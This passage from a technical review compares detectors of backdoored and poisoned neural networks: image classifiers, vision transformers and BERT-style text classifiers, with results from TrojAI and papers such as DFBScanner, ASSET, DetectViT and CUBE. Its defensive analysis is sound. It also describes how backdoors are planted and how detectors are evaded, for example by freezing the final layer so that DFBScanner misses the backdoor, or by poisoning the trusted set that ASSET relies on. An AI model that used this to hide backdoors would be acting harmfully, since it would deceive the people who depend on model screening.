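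Edraki and colleagues trained the ULP detector, with ten patterns, on 80% of the CIFAR-10 networks in Odysseus and tested it on the rest, so its drop in performance there did not come from meeting an unfamiliar kind of network. They attribute the drop to the mixture of architectures, which fits the trouble Kolouri and colleagues had moving between VGG and ResNet designs. The wider range of triggers and targets may have contributed just as much.

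Some of the loss could also come from a poorly placed threshold. ULPs caught 52% of the backdoored networks on average, with a spread of 36 percentage points between runs. Edraki and colleagues do not report an AUC, so the patterns may have ranked the networks better than the 68.6% figure reflects.

The colour-filter and added-noise rows are a closer test of whether a detector works on a new population, because those networks differ from the ones used for training. MNTD fell from 92.5% to 61.4% when the triggers were new filters. Edraki and colleagues obtained the 92.5% by running MNTD as a "white-box" detector; its original black-box form scored only 64.2% on the same Odysseus networks.

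Edraki and colleagues' own detector tests a network without learning from example networks. For a batch of clean images, it computes the small changes that push each image across the network's decision boundary into another class. These changes point in many directions in a clean network but tend to line up in a backdoored one. The detector combines them into one direction, adds a fixed amount of it to the remaining clean images and flags the network if more than half of them change class. This worked very well on Odysseus, which the same team had built, and less well on each successive round of TrojAI. The detector also requires clean images, and Edraki and colleagues considered the five per class available for Round 3 too few to find the right direction.

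### What the TrojAI contests found

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, launched the TrojAI programme in 2019 and began the work in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a long series of contests. In a typical round, NIST released labelled example networks, research teams used them to build detectors, and NIST tested the detectors on networks it had withheld.

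NIST and its partners later took detectors from three image-classification rounds and tested each on the networks from the other two. Several worked well mainly on their own round. The ARM-UCSD team's detector, for example, did well on Round 3 but poorly on Rounds 2 and 4. According to Edraki and colleagues, Round 3 resembles Round 2 except that its networks went through adversarial training, which uses deliberately perturbed images. This difference in training was apparently enough to make the detector perform poorly.

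Another team, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, did better over time. Some of its Round 4 detectors also worked well on Round 2 and reasonably on Round 3, but by then the team had seen example networks from both earlier rounds. None of its Round 3 detectors worked well on Round 4, which had not yet taken place when the team built them. Defenders usually face this same problem, because the next backdoored network may not resemble any in the training collection.

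Even within a round, a detector could memorise the released networks. Three early Round 4 submissions from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers scored very well on those networks and badly on the hidden ones. The next submission did worse on the released networks but better on the hidden ones. In later rounds, the organisers released fewer networks, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored model, to encourage methods that depended less on examples.

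Reese and colleagues conclude that two strategies emerged from the programme. Trigger inversion, used by Neural Cleanse, reconstructs a trigger from the suspect network. They call it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the networks grew larger. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in a network's parameters without running any inputs through it. It is much faster, but works best when the network is small and the defender has a set of example models for reference. Both kinds of method needed substantial rework before they could be used on data other than images.

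### Searching a network without its training data

*Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents two detectors designed to need neither the training data nor a population of trained models. One uses a single clean image per class, and the other can start from random noise.

The detector with clean images compares two ways of changing the network's answer. For each class $k$, it searches for one pattern $u^{(k)}$ that changes the network's answer on all images outside that class but leaves images of class $k$ alone. It also finds a separate pattern $s^{(k,i)}$ for each image $x_i$ that moves that image into class $k$. If $k$ is a backdoor's target, both patterns should exploit the same hidden shortcut and produce similar activations inside the network. The detector measures this as

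$$v_i^{(k)} = \cos\!\Big(r\big(\hat x_i(u^{(k)})\big),\; r\big(\hat x_i(s^{(k,i)})\big)\Big),$$

where $\hat x_i(\cdot)$ is the image with a pattern applied, $r$ gives the activations just before the final fully connected part of the network, and the cosine is 1 when the two lists of activations point the same way. Unlike Neural Cleanse, the test does not depend on the trigger being small.

The data-free detector starts from random images and alters them to excite hidden neurons as strongly as possible. In a backdoored network, the alterations can resemble the trigger. In one of Wang, Zhang and colleagues' examples, the search produced a recognisable trigger pattern from pure noise on a backdoored network but not on a clean one.

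MM-BD, a 2024 method by H. Wang, Xiang and colleagues, also starts from noise. For each class, it searches for the input that maximizes the gap between that class's logit and the highest logit of any other class. A backdoor tends to make this maximum gap unusually large for its target class.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.99 for both of their detectors on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ImageNet. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested the data-free detector on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean networks. It caught 22.4% of the backdoored networks and falsely flagged 10.5% of the clean ones. A detector with those rates cannot have an AUC much above 0.92. Yu and colleagues used a wider variety of attacks and network designs, and these searches seem sensitive to both.

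The searches are also slow. On 200-class Tiny-ImageNet networks, the data-free detector would take about 11 hours per network if it tried every class, and MM-BD took 30 minutes.

### Why weights are difficult to compare

Reading a network's weights takes almost no time, but the order of the units in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Swapping two hidden units together with all their connections changes the order of the weights without changing the network's outputs. The 500th weight in one network may therefore be unrelated to the 500th weight in another.

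One TrojAI team worked around this by sorting the weights in each layer by size before training a simple linear classifier on them. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.71 to 1.00 for ResNets trained from random starting weights on CIFAR-10, and from 0.54 to 0.87 for small digit classifiers. But for ResNets in a TrojAI image round, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80. The TrojAI models typically began as copies of a published network, so their units were already in matching order and sorting discarded useful information.

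The approach is attractive for families of networks with a shared ancestor, which are common in public libraries, but it has limits even there. In one object-detection round, none of the seven versions of this classifier exceeded an AUC of 0.56, while the best method from elsewhere reached 0.93.

The final layer avoids much of the difficulty because each row of weights belongs to a known class, and a row's average does not depend on the order of the hidden units. A TrojAI team at the University of California, San Diego found that the target class often has an unusually large row sum. In most common designs, the activations entering this layer cannot be negative, so large positive weights help the network output the target class for almost any input that carries the trigger. The team used Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier in a small sample, to check whether one class's sum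 was too far from the rest.

### How DFBScanner scores the final layer

Yu and colleagues found that this single clue was often missing. Their method, DFBScanner, combines many measurements of the final layer. They explain why many are needed by writing out what a backdoor has to achieve in that layer.

The logit for class $i$ is $w_i \cdot f(x) + b_i$, where $f(x)$ is the list of activations entering the layer, $w_i$ is the row of weights for that class and $b_i$ is its bias, a constant added to the score. Suppose the trigger shifts the activations by $\delta$. For the target class $t$ to beat another class $j$ by a margin $\Delta$, the network needs

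$$(w_t - w_j)\cdot f(x) + (w_t - w_j)\cdot \delta + (b_t - b_j) \;\ge\; \Delta.$$

For an image that belongs to class $j$, the first term is normally negative, so the other two terms have to make up the deficit. Training can turn $w_t$ towards the shift $\delta$ and enlarge it, or it can raise the bias $b_t$. If the first term is −5 and the required margin is 1, the other two terms must add up to at least 6.

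The target class stood out in different ways in different networks. In some of the examples Yu and colleagues plotted, it had the highest average weight. In a ResNet-18 with a blended trigger, its average weight was ordinary but its bias was the highest. In two other networks, it differed only in the shape of its weight distribution, which had a longer tail of low values.

DFBScanner first takes 12 measurements for each class, including the average weight, the variance, the length of the weight row, the bias and how far the row's direction differs from the other classes' rows. It then calculates in four ways how unusual each measurement is compared with the other classes. With two extra combinations of weight and bias, this makes 62 indicators.

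The method averages a selected set of indicators into one score per class. It then compares this list of scores, $s$, with the average list from clean networks, $\bar s$, using cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(s,\bar s) = \frac{\sum_i s_i \bar s_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \bar s_i^2}}.$$

Suppose the clean average is 0.5 for each of three classes. A network with scores of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.55 has a similarity of 0.997 to that average, while one with scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9 has a similarity of 0.923. A threshold of 0.98 would flag only the second network. DFBScanner then treats the class with the highest score, here the third, as the likely target.

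DFBScanner needs no images and never runs the suspect network, but it does need example networks, so it is "data-free" only in the same limited sense as ULPs. Yu and colleagues used 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose the indicators and the threshold, and the clean models to compute the average scores. In the best-performing version, they made these choices separately for each combination of network design and dataset.

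### Results on 5,506 networks

Yu and colleagues' benchmark covers digits, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet, and contains 5,124 backdoored and 382 clean networks. For the main comparison, they used 1,200 of the backdoored networks and 210 of the clean ones. They discuss ULPs but did not run them or MNTD, so neither method is directly compared with DFBScanner. They tuned the thresholds of Neural Cleanse, MM-BD and DQ (their name for the outlier test on average final-layer weights) for each design and dataset, which should have helped those methods.

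| Method | What it examines | Clean images needed | Example networks needed | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULPs | Logits on learned images | No | Yes | not run | not run |
| MNTD | Outputs on learned inputs | Yes | Yes | not run | not run |
| Neural Cleanse | Size of reconstructed triggers | Yes | Only for tuning | 45.3% | 13.8% |
| Data-free detector of Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Neuron responses to altered noise | No | Only for tuning | 22.4% | 10.5% |
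| MM-BD | Largest lead in the logits | No | Only for tuning | 38.7% | 21.4% |
| DQ | Average final-layer weights | No | Only for tuning | 64.1% | 11.4% |
| DFBScanner | Final-layer weights and biases | No | Yes | 97.17% | 0.95% |

DFBScanner took about a millisecond per network on an ordinary processor. It detected all 120 backdoored networks in which each source class had its own target, and all 40 in which an attacker planted the backdoor by flipping individual bits of a trained network.

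DFBScanner's true-positive rate varied by dataset and architecture. In the smaller selection, it detected 99% of the backdoored traffic-sign networks, which make up 60% of the backdoored models, but only 88% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. In the full collection, it detected two thirds of the backdoors in a small CIFAR-10 network with six convolutional layers. Yu and colleagues suggest that designs with several fully connected layers spread the anomaly beyond the final one.

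Their tests partly show whether DFBScanner works on new attacks. When they tuned it on a random half of the attacks, the true-positive rate on the full collection was still 88% for CIFAR-10 and at least 96% for the other datasets. They did not tune it on one network design or dataset and test it on another. They also trained all the networks themselves with fixed recipes, so the results do not show how DFBScanner would handle a clean network that someone else had trained differently.

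An attacker who knows about DFBScanner can evade it. Yu and colleagues trained clean networks, froze their final layers and then trained the backdoor into the earlier layers. DFBScanner caught 11.7% of these networks on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on GTSRB. The evasion lowered clean accuracy by two to three percentage points and attack success rate by eight to nine, losses that many attackers would accept.

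### Screening a public model library

DFBScanner detected 97.22% of all 4,320 backdoored networks of the ordinary kind, in which the trigger causes images of every class to be classified as one target class. This was almost the same rate as on the smaller selection, but the false-positive rate rose from 0.95% (2 of 210 clean networks) to 4.19% (16 of 382).

The 210 networks were a random selection from the 382, so the other 172 must have produced 14 of the 16 false alarms, a rate of about 8%. A random draw would give such an uneven split only about once in a thousand tries, so the two runs may have differed in some way that Yu and colleagues do not mention. The rate from the full collection is safer to plan with.

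The difference matters a great deal in a library where few networks are backdoored. Suppose a library holds 10,000 networks and 1 in 100 has a backdoor:

| Rates used | Backdoored networks flagged | Clean networks flagged | Share of flagged networks that are backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.17% and 0.95% | 97 of 100 | 94 of 9,900 | 51% |
| 97.22% and 4.19% | 97 of 100 | 415 of 9,900 | 19% |

With the second pair of rates, a library that removed every flagged network would delete more than four clean networks for each backdoored one. If only 1 network in 1,000 had a backdoor, about 2% of the flagged networks would be backdoored.

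An alarm should therefore lead to a second test. One of the TrojAI teams proposes using weight analysis to pick out suspect networks and trigger inversion to confirm them. At the speed Yu and colleagues measured for Neural Cleanse on traffic-sign networks, checking 10,000 networks one after another would take well over a year, while checking only the 512 flagged ones would take 26 days.

The confirmation step has to be reliable, though. If Neural Cleanse performed as it did in Yu and colleagues' benchmark, and its mistakes were unrelated to DFBScanner's, it would confirm the alarms on 44 of the 97 backdoored networks and 57 of the 415 clean ones. The share of correct alarms would rise from 19% to 43%, but the library would miss more than half of the backdoors. It could keep a warning on the unconfirmed networks instead of clearing them.

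Some of the false alarms may point to real weaknesses. Reese and colleagues found that clean networks often learn exploitable shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker could use such a "natural trojan" much like a planted one, so a reconstructed trigger that works does not prove that someone tampered with the network.

A library can also compare its networks with one another. Yu and colleagues mixed up to three backdoored networks into each group of clean ones with the same design and dataset, then looked for the networks whose scores least resembled the rest of the group. With three in each group, they found 51 of the 54 backdoored networks and flagged none of the 382 clean ones. This version needs no clean reference scores or preset threshold, although Yu and colleagues do not say whether they still used the indicators chosen on their example models. It needs a group of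 comparable networks, which in these tests included between 11 and 25 clean ones. A library could form such groups for popular designs and datasets, but could not use this method on a network with no comparable ones.

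## Vision transformers

Chen and colleagues developed activation clustering on convolutional networks, as Kolouri and colleagues did ULPs. Vision transformers have since become a common alternative, both as image classifiers and as the image-processing part of larger systems. A defender can run both methods on a transformer without changing them, but few researchers have measured whether they detect poisoning or backdoors there.

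### From image patches to logits

A vision transformer divides an image into equal squares called patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 in total. Each patch contains 768 numbers (three colour values for each of its 256 pixels), which a linear layer converts into a vector called a token. This layer uses the same weights for every patch, so the network adds to each token a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The network also includes an extra token, called the class token, which belongs to no patch and collects information about the whole image.

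The tokens then pass through a stack of blocks (12 in the widely used ViT-B model). In each block, self-attention moves information between tokens, and then a small fully connected network processes each token separately. Both steps add their results to the existing tokens.

For self-attention, the network computes three vectors from each token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Token $i$ receives a weighted average of all the values,

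$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_l \exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt d)},$$

where $d$ is the length of the queries and keys. If the scores $q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d$ for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Each block repeats this calculation in parallel with several sets of weights, called attention heads, so one head can attend to a dog's ears while another attends to the grass.

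After the last block, a linear layer turns the class token into logits. Some designs, such as Swin, have no class token and use the average of all tokens instead.

### Activation clustering after fine-tuning

Activation clustering needs one vector per training image. In a vision transformer, this vector is the class token or the average of the tokens, taken just before the final linear layer. It has 768 dimensions in ViT-B. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged, and it still depends on poisoned and clean images having separable activations.

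People rarely train a vision transformer from scratch on a small dataset. They usually download one already trained on a large dataset such as ImageNet, replace its final layer and continue training on their own images. This is called fine-tuning, and it may update all the weights or only those of the final layer.

If training changes only the final layer, the poison cannot affect the activations that the defender clusters. A stop sign with a sticker gets the same vector whether it is labeled "stop" or "speed limit". K-means may still find the poisoned images if they all come from one class, because they look like stop signs among speed limit signs. But if they come from nine different classes, they probably stay in nine separate groups, and a split into two cannot isolate them.

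Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, tested activation clustering on a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, which they fine-tuned on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They call the model ViT-Tiny in one place and ViT-Small in another. They ran the same four attacks on this transformer and on a ResNet-18, a convolutional network, which they fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

| Attack and share of training set poisoned | Layers updated | Transformer: poison found | Transformer: clean images flagged | ResNet-18: poison found | ResNet-18: clean images flagged |
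|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch, 20% | All | 34.6% | 46.2% | 21.6% | 46.3% |
| Clean-label (Sleeper Agent), 5% | All | 18.0% | 14.5% | 57.2% | 32.5% |
| Blended, 20% | Last only | 9.8% | 60.3% | 0.6% | 46.9% |
| Clean-label (Hidden Trigger), 5% | Last only | 8.4% | 13.3% | 41.6% | 34.4% |

In three of the four transformer tests, the method flagged a larger share of the clean images than of the poisoned ones, so deleting the same number of images at random would have removed more poisoned images. After filtering and retraining, the four backdoors still worked on 56.3% to 99.6% of triggered images.

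These results do not show that activation clustering works worse on transformers than on convolutional networks. It worked better on the ResNet-18 for the two clean-label attacks and worse for the other two, and the datasets were different. Fine-tuning seems to matter more than architecture. When Pan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 20% poisoning, activation clustering found 89% of the BadNets images and 97% of the blended ones. On the fine-tuned ResNet-18, it found 22% and less than 1%, respectively.

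Pan and colleagues argue that a pretrained network already has useful features, so poisoned and clean images are less separated than in a network trained from scratch on the poisoned data. Their activation plots show more overlap after fine-tuning. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the fine-tuning sets were also much smaller than the full CIFAR-10 training set.

The amount of poison was also unusually large. With ten equal classes, falsely labeling 20% of the training set as the target class makes about two thirds of that class poisoned. A clean-label attack on 5% of the training set poisons half of the target class if it leaves the other classes alone. Activation clustering normally assumes that poison is a minority of its class. The amount of poison cannot fully explain the transformer's results, because activation clustering found most of the poison at the 20% rate in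 the network trained from scratch. The method might still have done better on the transformer with less poison, but Pan and colleagues did not test that.

In the same transformer tests, other detectors found more of the poison than activation clustering, which found 17.7%. Beatrix, which examines how activations vary together, found 76.9% on average and flagged 10.2% of the clean images. SPECTRE found 39.1% and spectral signatures found 27.0%. The activations therefore still contained traces of the poison that splitting them into two clusters missed.

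Pan and colleagues' method, ASSET, trains a separate detector to force clean and poisoned images apart, rather than relying on them to separate on their own. The training uses 1,000 trusted images without labels and has two opposing steps. The first step lowers a loss on the trusted images, and the second raises it on the most suspicious part of the training set. Clean training images resemble the trusted ones, so the two steps largely cancel out for them. The first step does little to lower the loss on poisoned images, so their loss ends up high.

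On the transformer, ASSET found between 90.8% and 99.6% of the poison and flagged at most 0.53% of the clean images. But it relies heavily on the trusted set being clean. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, one poisoned image among the 1,000 trusted ones lowered detection from 99.5% to 85.4%, and ten lowered it to 0.16%.

An attacker can also poison the pretraining data. In self-supervised pretraining, a network learns from unlabeled images, for instance by reconstructing hidden parts of a picture. Without labels, activation clustering cannot examine each class separately, so Pan and colleagues clustered all the images together. This detected between 6.7% and 36.8% of the poison in three attacks on a ResNet-18, but they did not repeat the test on a transformer. They tested ASSET on self-supervised transformers, where it detected between 88.6% and 98.8% of the poison.

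### How the trigger reaches the class token

Newer work helps to explain what a defender might find in a transformer's activations. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied backdoored ViT-B models whose triggers they knew. For each layer $l$, they averaged the change that the trigger causes in the activations:

$$r^l = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\tilde x_i^{\,l} - x_i^{\,l}\big),$$

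where $x_i^{\,l}$ are the activations for a clean image and $\tilde x_i^{\,l}$ those for the same image with the trigger. If a backdoor depends on this one direction, then removing the direction from the network should disable it. They did this by changing each weight matrix $W$ that writes to the tokens to $W - \hat r\hat r^{\top}W$, where $\hat r$ is the direction from the layer that represented the backdoor best.

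Across 33 backdoored transformers, the change lowered the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. The main exception was a blended trigger on CIFAR-100. In a separate test with the weights unchanged, adding the direction to the tokens of clean images made the networks assign 93.7% of those images to the target class.

The direction appears in the class token only after several blocks. Adding it to the class token alone had almost no effect in the early layers, but the attack success rate then rose sharply within two or three layers. For an invisible trigger that varies from image to image, the rise began around the fifth or sixth of the 12 blocks. A defender who clustered class tokens from the first few blocks would probably find nothing, so Chen and colleagues' choice of the last hidden layer makes sense for transformers too.

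But a consistent direction does not guarantee two clusters. Karayalçin and colleagues compared each image with a triggered copy of itself, and they did not run activation clustering on their models. Activation clustering compares triggered images from one class with ordinary images from another. K-means separates the triggered images from the ordinary ones only if the shift is large relative to the natural variation within the class.

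They write, citing *BackdoorBench* (2024), that defenses which work well on convolutional networks become much weaker on vision transformers. *BackdoorBench* covers 12 attacks, 16 defenses and four network designs. The claim is about defenses as a group, so it is weaker evidence about activation clustering than Pan and colleagues' direct tests.

### ULPs without convolutional layers

Building a ULP detector requires a model's logits and their gradients with respect to the input pixels (using the detector requires only the logits). A vision transformer provides both, so the method runs on it unchanged.

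Convolution matters only for explaining why the patterns work. Kolouri and colleagues' explanation relies on the network responding to a trigger-like shape almost wherever it appears in a pattern.

This argument is weaker for a transformer. Its first layer processes every patch the same way, but a shape produces different tokens when a patch border cuts through it than when it lies inside one patch. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image from 32 to 224 pixels makes a 5-pixel-wide trigger 35 pixels wide, so it overlaps three or four patches in each direction. Moving the trigger by one original pixel shifts it by 7 pixels in the enlarged image, which changes the part that falls into each patch. The position vectors also make the tokens differ.

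Experiments by Karayalçin and colleagues support this. For triggers with a fixed pattern, they conclude that early layers represent different parts of the trigger with different features, and that the network has to detect them in a position-dependent way. A trigger-like shape in the wrong place might therefore fail to activate the backdoor.

But the optimisation can use any consistent difference between the logits of clean and backdoored networks, so it does not rely on the explanation being correct. The results with random images on MNIST suggest that it can use even differences unrelated to the trigger's shape. An attacker who places the trigger at random positions during training may also teach a transformer to recognise it in many places.

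Kolouri and colleagues tested ULPs only on VGG-like and ResNet-like networks. Pan, Karayalçin, Yu and their colleagues later worked on transformers, but did not test ULPs on them either. This lack of results is not evidence that ULPs fail on transformers.

A detector for transformers would probably need its own model population, since patterns optimised on one family of convolutional networks worked less well on the other. Training 1,000 large transformers from scratch would be expensive, but fine-tuning pretrained ones could reduce the cost. Karayalçin and colleagues planted backdoors in two pretrained transformers by fine-tuning them for five epochs with a patch trigger and 20 with a subtle image distortion. Models in a population built this way would all start from the same pretrained network, so a defender would also need to test the detector on models that started from a different one.

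### Attention and patch-based defenses

Several defenses for vision transformers examine each image as it reaches the trained network. Early work includes *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022) and *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2022). The second paper's defense drops or shuffles patches in copies of an image, then checks how the network's label changes. Dropping patches is meant for triggers that cover a small area, and shuffling is meant for faint patterns blended over the whole image.

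Dropping patches can help reveal a trigger that fits into one patch. If ten copies of an image each lose a random half of their patches, the trigger has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of remaining in all ten. A dog that fills much of the picture should still be recognisable in most of them. The network's label is therefore likely to change more often for a triggered image than for a clean one.

In *DetectViT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) later tested the patch-processing defense against two attacks with specially optimised patch triggers. The defense caught 90.6% and 87.6% of the triggered images but also flagged 18.4% and 21.4% of the clean ones. In these tests, 5% of the images contained a trigger, so at the first attack's rates, 10,000 images would produce about 453 correct alarms and 1,750 false ones.

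The first of these attacks, BadViT by Yuan and colleagues, uses a patch that draws the network's attention to itself. Huang and colleagues compared how individual attention heads respond to clean and triggered images. On a clean image, the heads usually attend to different areas and concentrate their attention to a similar degree. A conspicuous patch trigger makes nearly all of them attend to the same spot. With a blended trigger, some heads spread their attention across the image while others focus on a few patches.

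Their detector, DetectViT, measures both effects using the attention that the class token pays to each patch. It scales each head's attention weights so that they add up to 1. For the first effect, it computes the cosine similarity between every pair of heads in a layer and takes the average:

$$c^{(\ell)} = \frac{2}{H(H-1)}\sum_{h<h'} \cos\!\big(\tilde a^{(\ell,h)},\,\tilde a^{(\ell,h')}\big).$$

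Here $H$ is the number of heads and $\tilde a^{(\ell,h)}$ is the attention of head $h$ in layer $\ell$. For example, in an image with three patches, heads with weights of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.26. If a trigger in the middle patch changes the weights to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.05, 0.9, 0.05), the similarity rises to 0.995.

For the second effect, DetectViT uses entropy, which is low when a head focuses on a few patches and high when it spreads its attention widely. An even spread over 196 patches has an entropy of about 5.3, and an even split between four patches has an entropy of about 1.4. A large variance in entropy between heads suggests a blended trigger. For each measure, the detector takes the highest value over all layers and flags the image if that value is more than three standard deviations above the average for clean images. Setting these thresholds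 takes only 64 to 128 clean images, which can come from an unrelated dataset.

On CLIP, a system that learns to match images with captions, DetectViT detected every image with a patch trigger and flagged 0.17% of clean images. Huang and colleagues also tested it on LLaVA, which combines a vision transformer with a language model to describe pictures. Such systems have no fixed list of image classes, so activation clustering cannot split their training data by class, and there are no class logits for ULPs to use.

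Karayalçin and colleagues say that earlier attention-based defenses worked well only against patch triggers, and they also cite newer attacks designed to avoid detection. DetectViT's second measure addresses blended triggers. Huang and colleagues report that their method also withstands attackers who know about it, but they tested only four main attacks, three of which used optimised patches.

### DFBScanner on a vision transformer

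DFBScanner looks for anomalies in the final layer, which has one row of weights per class in both transformers and convolutional networks. In tests by Yu and colleagues, it detected 96.8% of the backdoored ViT-B models trained on Tiny-ImageNet. It missed about nine of the 280 models, which covered seven attacks with 40 target classes each. Its detection rates for the three convolutional designs on the same dataset were between 97.9% and 100%.

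The simpler test of average final-layer weights failed on the transformers. One likely reason is that the numbers in a transformer's class token can be negative, so large positive weights do not reliably raise the target class's logit.

Yu and colleagues do not report a separate false-positive rate for the transformers. DFBScanner flagged 6 of the 84 clean Tiny-ImageNet networks (7.14%). Since 21 of the 84 were transformers, the rate for transformers could be anywhere from 0% to 29% (6 of 21).

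The results from one architecture on one dataset show that backdoors can leave detectable traces in a transformer's final layer, but not how often this happens in other transformers. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, so an unusual class can be compared with many others. DFBScanner detected fewer of the backdoored convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and Yu and colleagues did not test transformers on that dataset. All the attacks on the transformers poisoned 10% of the training data, and the method's settings came from example networks with the same architecture and training dataset.

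Fine-tuning could be a particular problem. Huang and colleagues note that a backdoor in a pretrained network can survive it. If a user downloads such a network and trains a new final layer on clean images, the poisoned data never directly shapes that layer's weights. This resembles the frozen-final-layer evasion, which defeated DFBScanner on most of the convolutional networks where Yu and colleagues tried it, though they did not try it on transformers.

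Karayalçin and colleagues propose a weight test that also examines earlier layers. To look for a shortcut from these layers to one class, they multiply each class's final-layer weights by the weights that write to the tokens early in the network. A class's score is the sum of the results whose size exceeds a threshold. The test reports a backdoor if the highest score exceeds the second highest by more than three standard deviations, calculated from all scores except the highest.

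This test needs no images and takes about a minute per network. It easily detected two subtle triggers, one that slightly warps the image and one that reduces its range of colours. Results were borderline for an invisible pattern that changes from image to image, and the test failed on patch triggers, which attention-based defenses detect best. Karayalçin and colleagues expect that an attacker with full control of training could evade the test fairly easily.

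## Transformer text classifiers

Chen and colleagues tested activation clustering on text only once, using a convolutional classifier and film reviews with a fixed signature. Later work on text classification mostly uses transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa, which developers pretrain on large amounts of text and users fine-tune for their own tasks. These models split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and look up a vector for each token in a table. The vectors pass through attention blocks like those of a vision transformer, and a final layer usually computes the logits from a class token at the start of the text.

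Activation clustering runs on such a model without changes, because the class token provides one vector per text and the defender can still group the training texts by label. The triggers, however, have become more varied. *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) compares four kinds: a rare word, an inserted sentence, an unusual sentence structure and a distinctive style, such as that of the Bible.

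Structure and style triggers require the attacker to rewrite the text, so there may be no single suspicious word for a defender to find. Rewriting also changes the meaning. On a scale where 100 means identical, texts with a word trigger scored 93 for similarity to the original, compared with 66 for a structure trigger and 59 for a style trigger.

### CUBE: clustering by density

CUBE, Cui and colleagues' method, is closely based on activation clustering. The defender fine-tunes a transformer on the whole suspect dataset and records its representation of each training text. UMAP reduces these representations to ten dimensions, and HDBSCAN divides them into clusters. The defender keeps only the largest cluster for each label and trains a new classifier on the remaining texts.

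UMAP connects each point to its nearest neighbours and arranges the points in fewer dimensions so that neighbours stay close together. HDBSCAN looks for dense groups separated by emptier regions. It measures the distance between two points $a$ and $b$ as

$$d_k(a,b) = \max\{\,r_k(a),\; r_k(b),\; d(a,b)\,\},$$

where $d(a,b)$ is their ordinary distance and $r_k$ is a point's distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. A point in a sparse region has a large $r_k$, so this measure moves it away from all the others. The algorithm links points that are close by this measure, gradually lowers the distance it allows and watches where groups break apart. It keeps groups that persist over a wide range of distances and have at least a minimum number of members. Other points count as noise.

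For the values 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 5.0, 9.0, 9.1 and 9.2, with a minimum of three points per cluster, HDBSCAN can find two clusters and leave 5.0 as noise, while k-means with two clusters has to put 5.0 in one of them. More importantly, HDBSCAN can pick out a small, distinct group that k-means would fail to separate, provided the group reaches the minimum size.

HDBSCAN can also leave an unpoisoned class almost whole, which k-means with two clusters cannot do. CUBE therefore skips the test for whether a class contains poison. On unpoisoned film reviews, filtering lowered the new classifier's accuracy only slightly, from 91.1% to 90.7%. But if a clean class forms several dense groups, CUBE will discard all but the largest.

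### Results by type of trigger

Cui and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training texts in each of SST-2 (short film-review excerpts), a hate-speech dataset and a four-class news dataset. They picked the texts at random from all classes, so some already had the target label. If the classes were equal in size, the poisoned texts made up about 18% of the target class in SST-2 and 31% in the news data.

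They protected a BERT model but computed CUBE's representations with RoBERTa, because it worked better against structure and style triggers. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The "ideal" columns show the result of removing exactly the poisoned texts.

| Trigger | Reviews, no defense | Reviews, CUBE | Reviews, ideal | Hate speech, CUBE | Hate speech, ideal | News, CUBE | News, ideal |
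|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100 | 15.9 | 12.3 | 100 | 7.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Sentence | 100 | 24.0 | 15.4 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Structure | 86.1 | 45.6 | 32.5 | 10.5 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Style | 77.3 | 22.4 | 29.0 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

Even with ideal filtering, structure triggers on film reviews have a success rate of 32.5%, because the classifier misclassifies many of the rewritten reviews even without a backdoor. CUBE's 45.6% is therefore about 13 percentage points worse than the best possible result. Some of the other differences are probably due to chance, since CUBE cannot really do better than an ideal filter.

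On film reviews, structure and style triggers had a success rate 2 to 8 percentage points higher with each of the four older defenses that Cui and colleagues tested than with no defense. One of these defenses, BKI, searches the training set for suspicious words. It lowered the success rate of the word trigger to 15.8%, about as far as CUBE did, but left the structure trigger at 88.5%. CUBE can detect a rewritten text because it uses the model's representation of the whole text.

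CUBE failed on the word trigger in the hate-speech data, where the backdoor still worked on every triggered text. Cui and colleagues do not explain this. They write that CUBE beat the other defenses on all datasets, but here ONION, which deletes words that make a text less fluent, lowered the backdoor's success rate to 43.4%. CUBE probably failed because the poisoned texts ended up in the same cluster as the clean texts. If it had instead kept a poisoned cluster in place of the clean one, the classifier trained on the remaining texts would probably not have been 95.1% accurate on clean texts.

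On news articles with structure or style triggers, CUBE removed the backdoor but lowered clean accuracy from about 90% to 87–88%. Ideal filtering would have given 91%, so CUBE must have discarded useful clean articles along with the poisoned ones.

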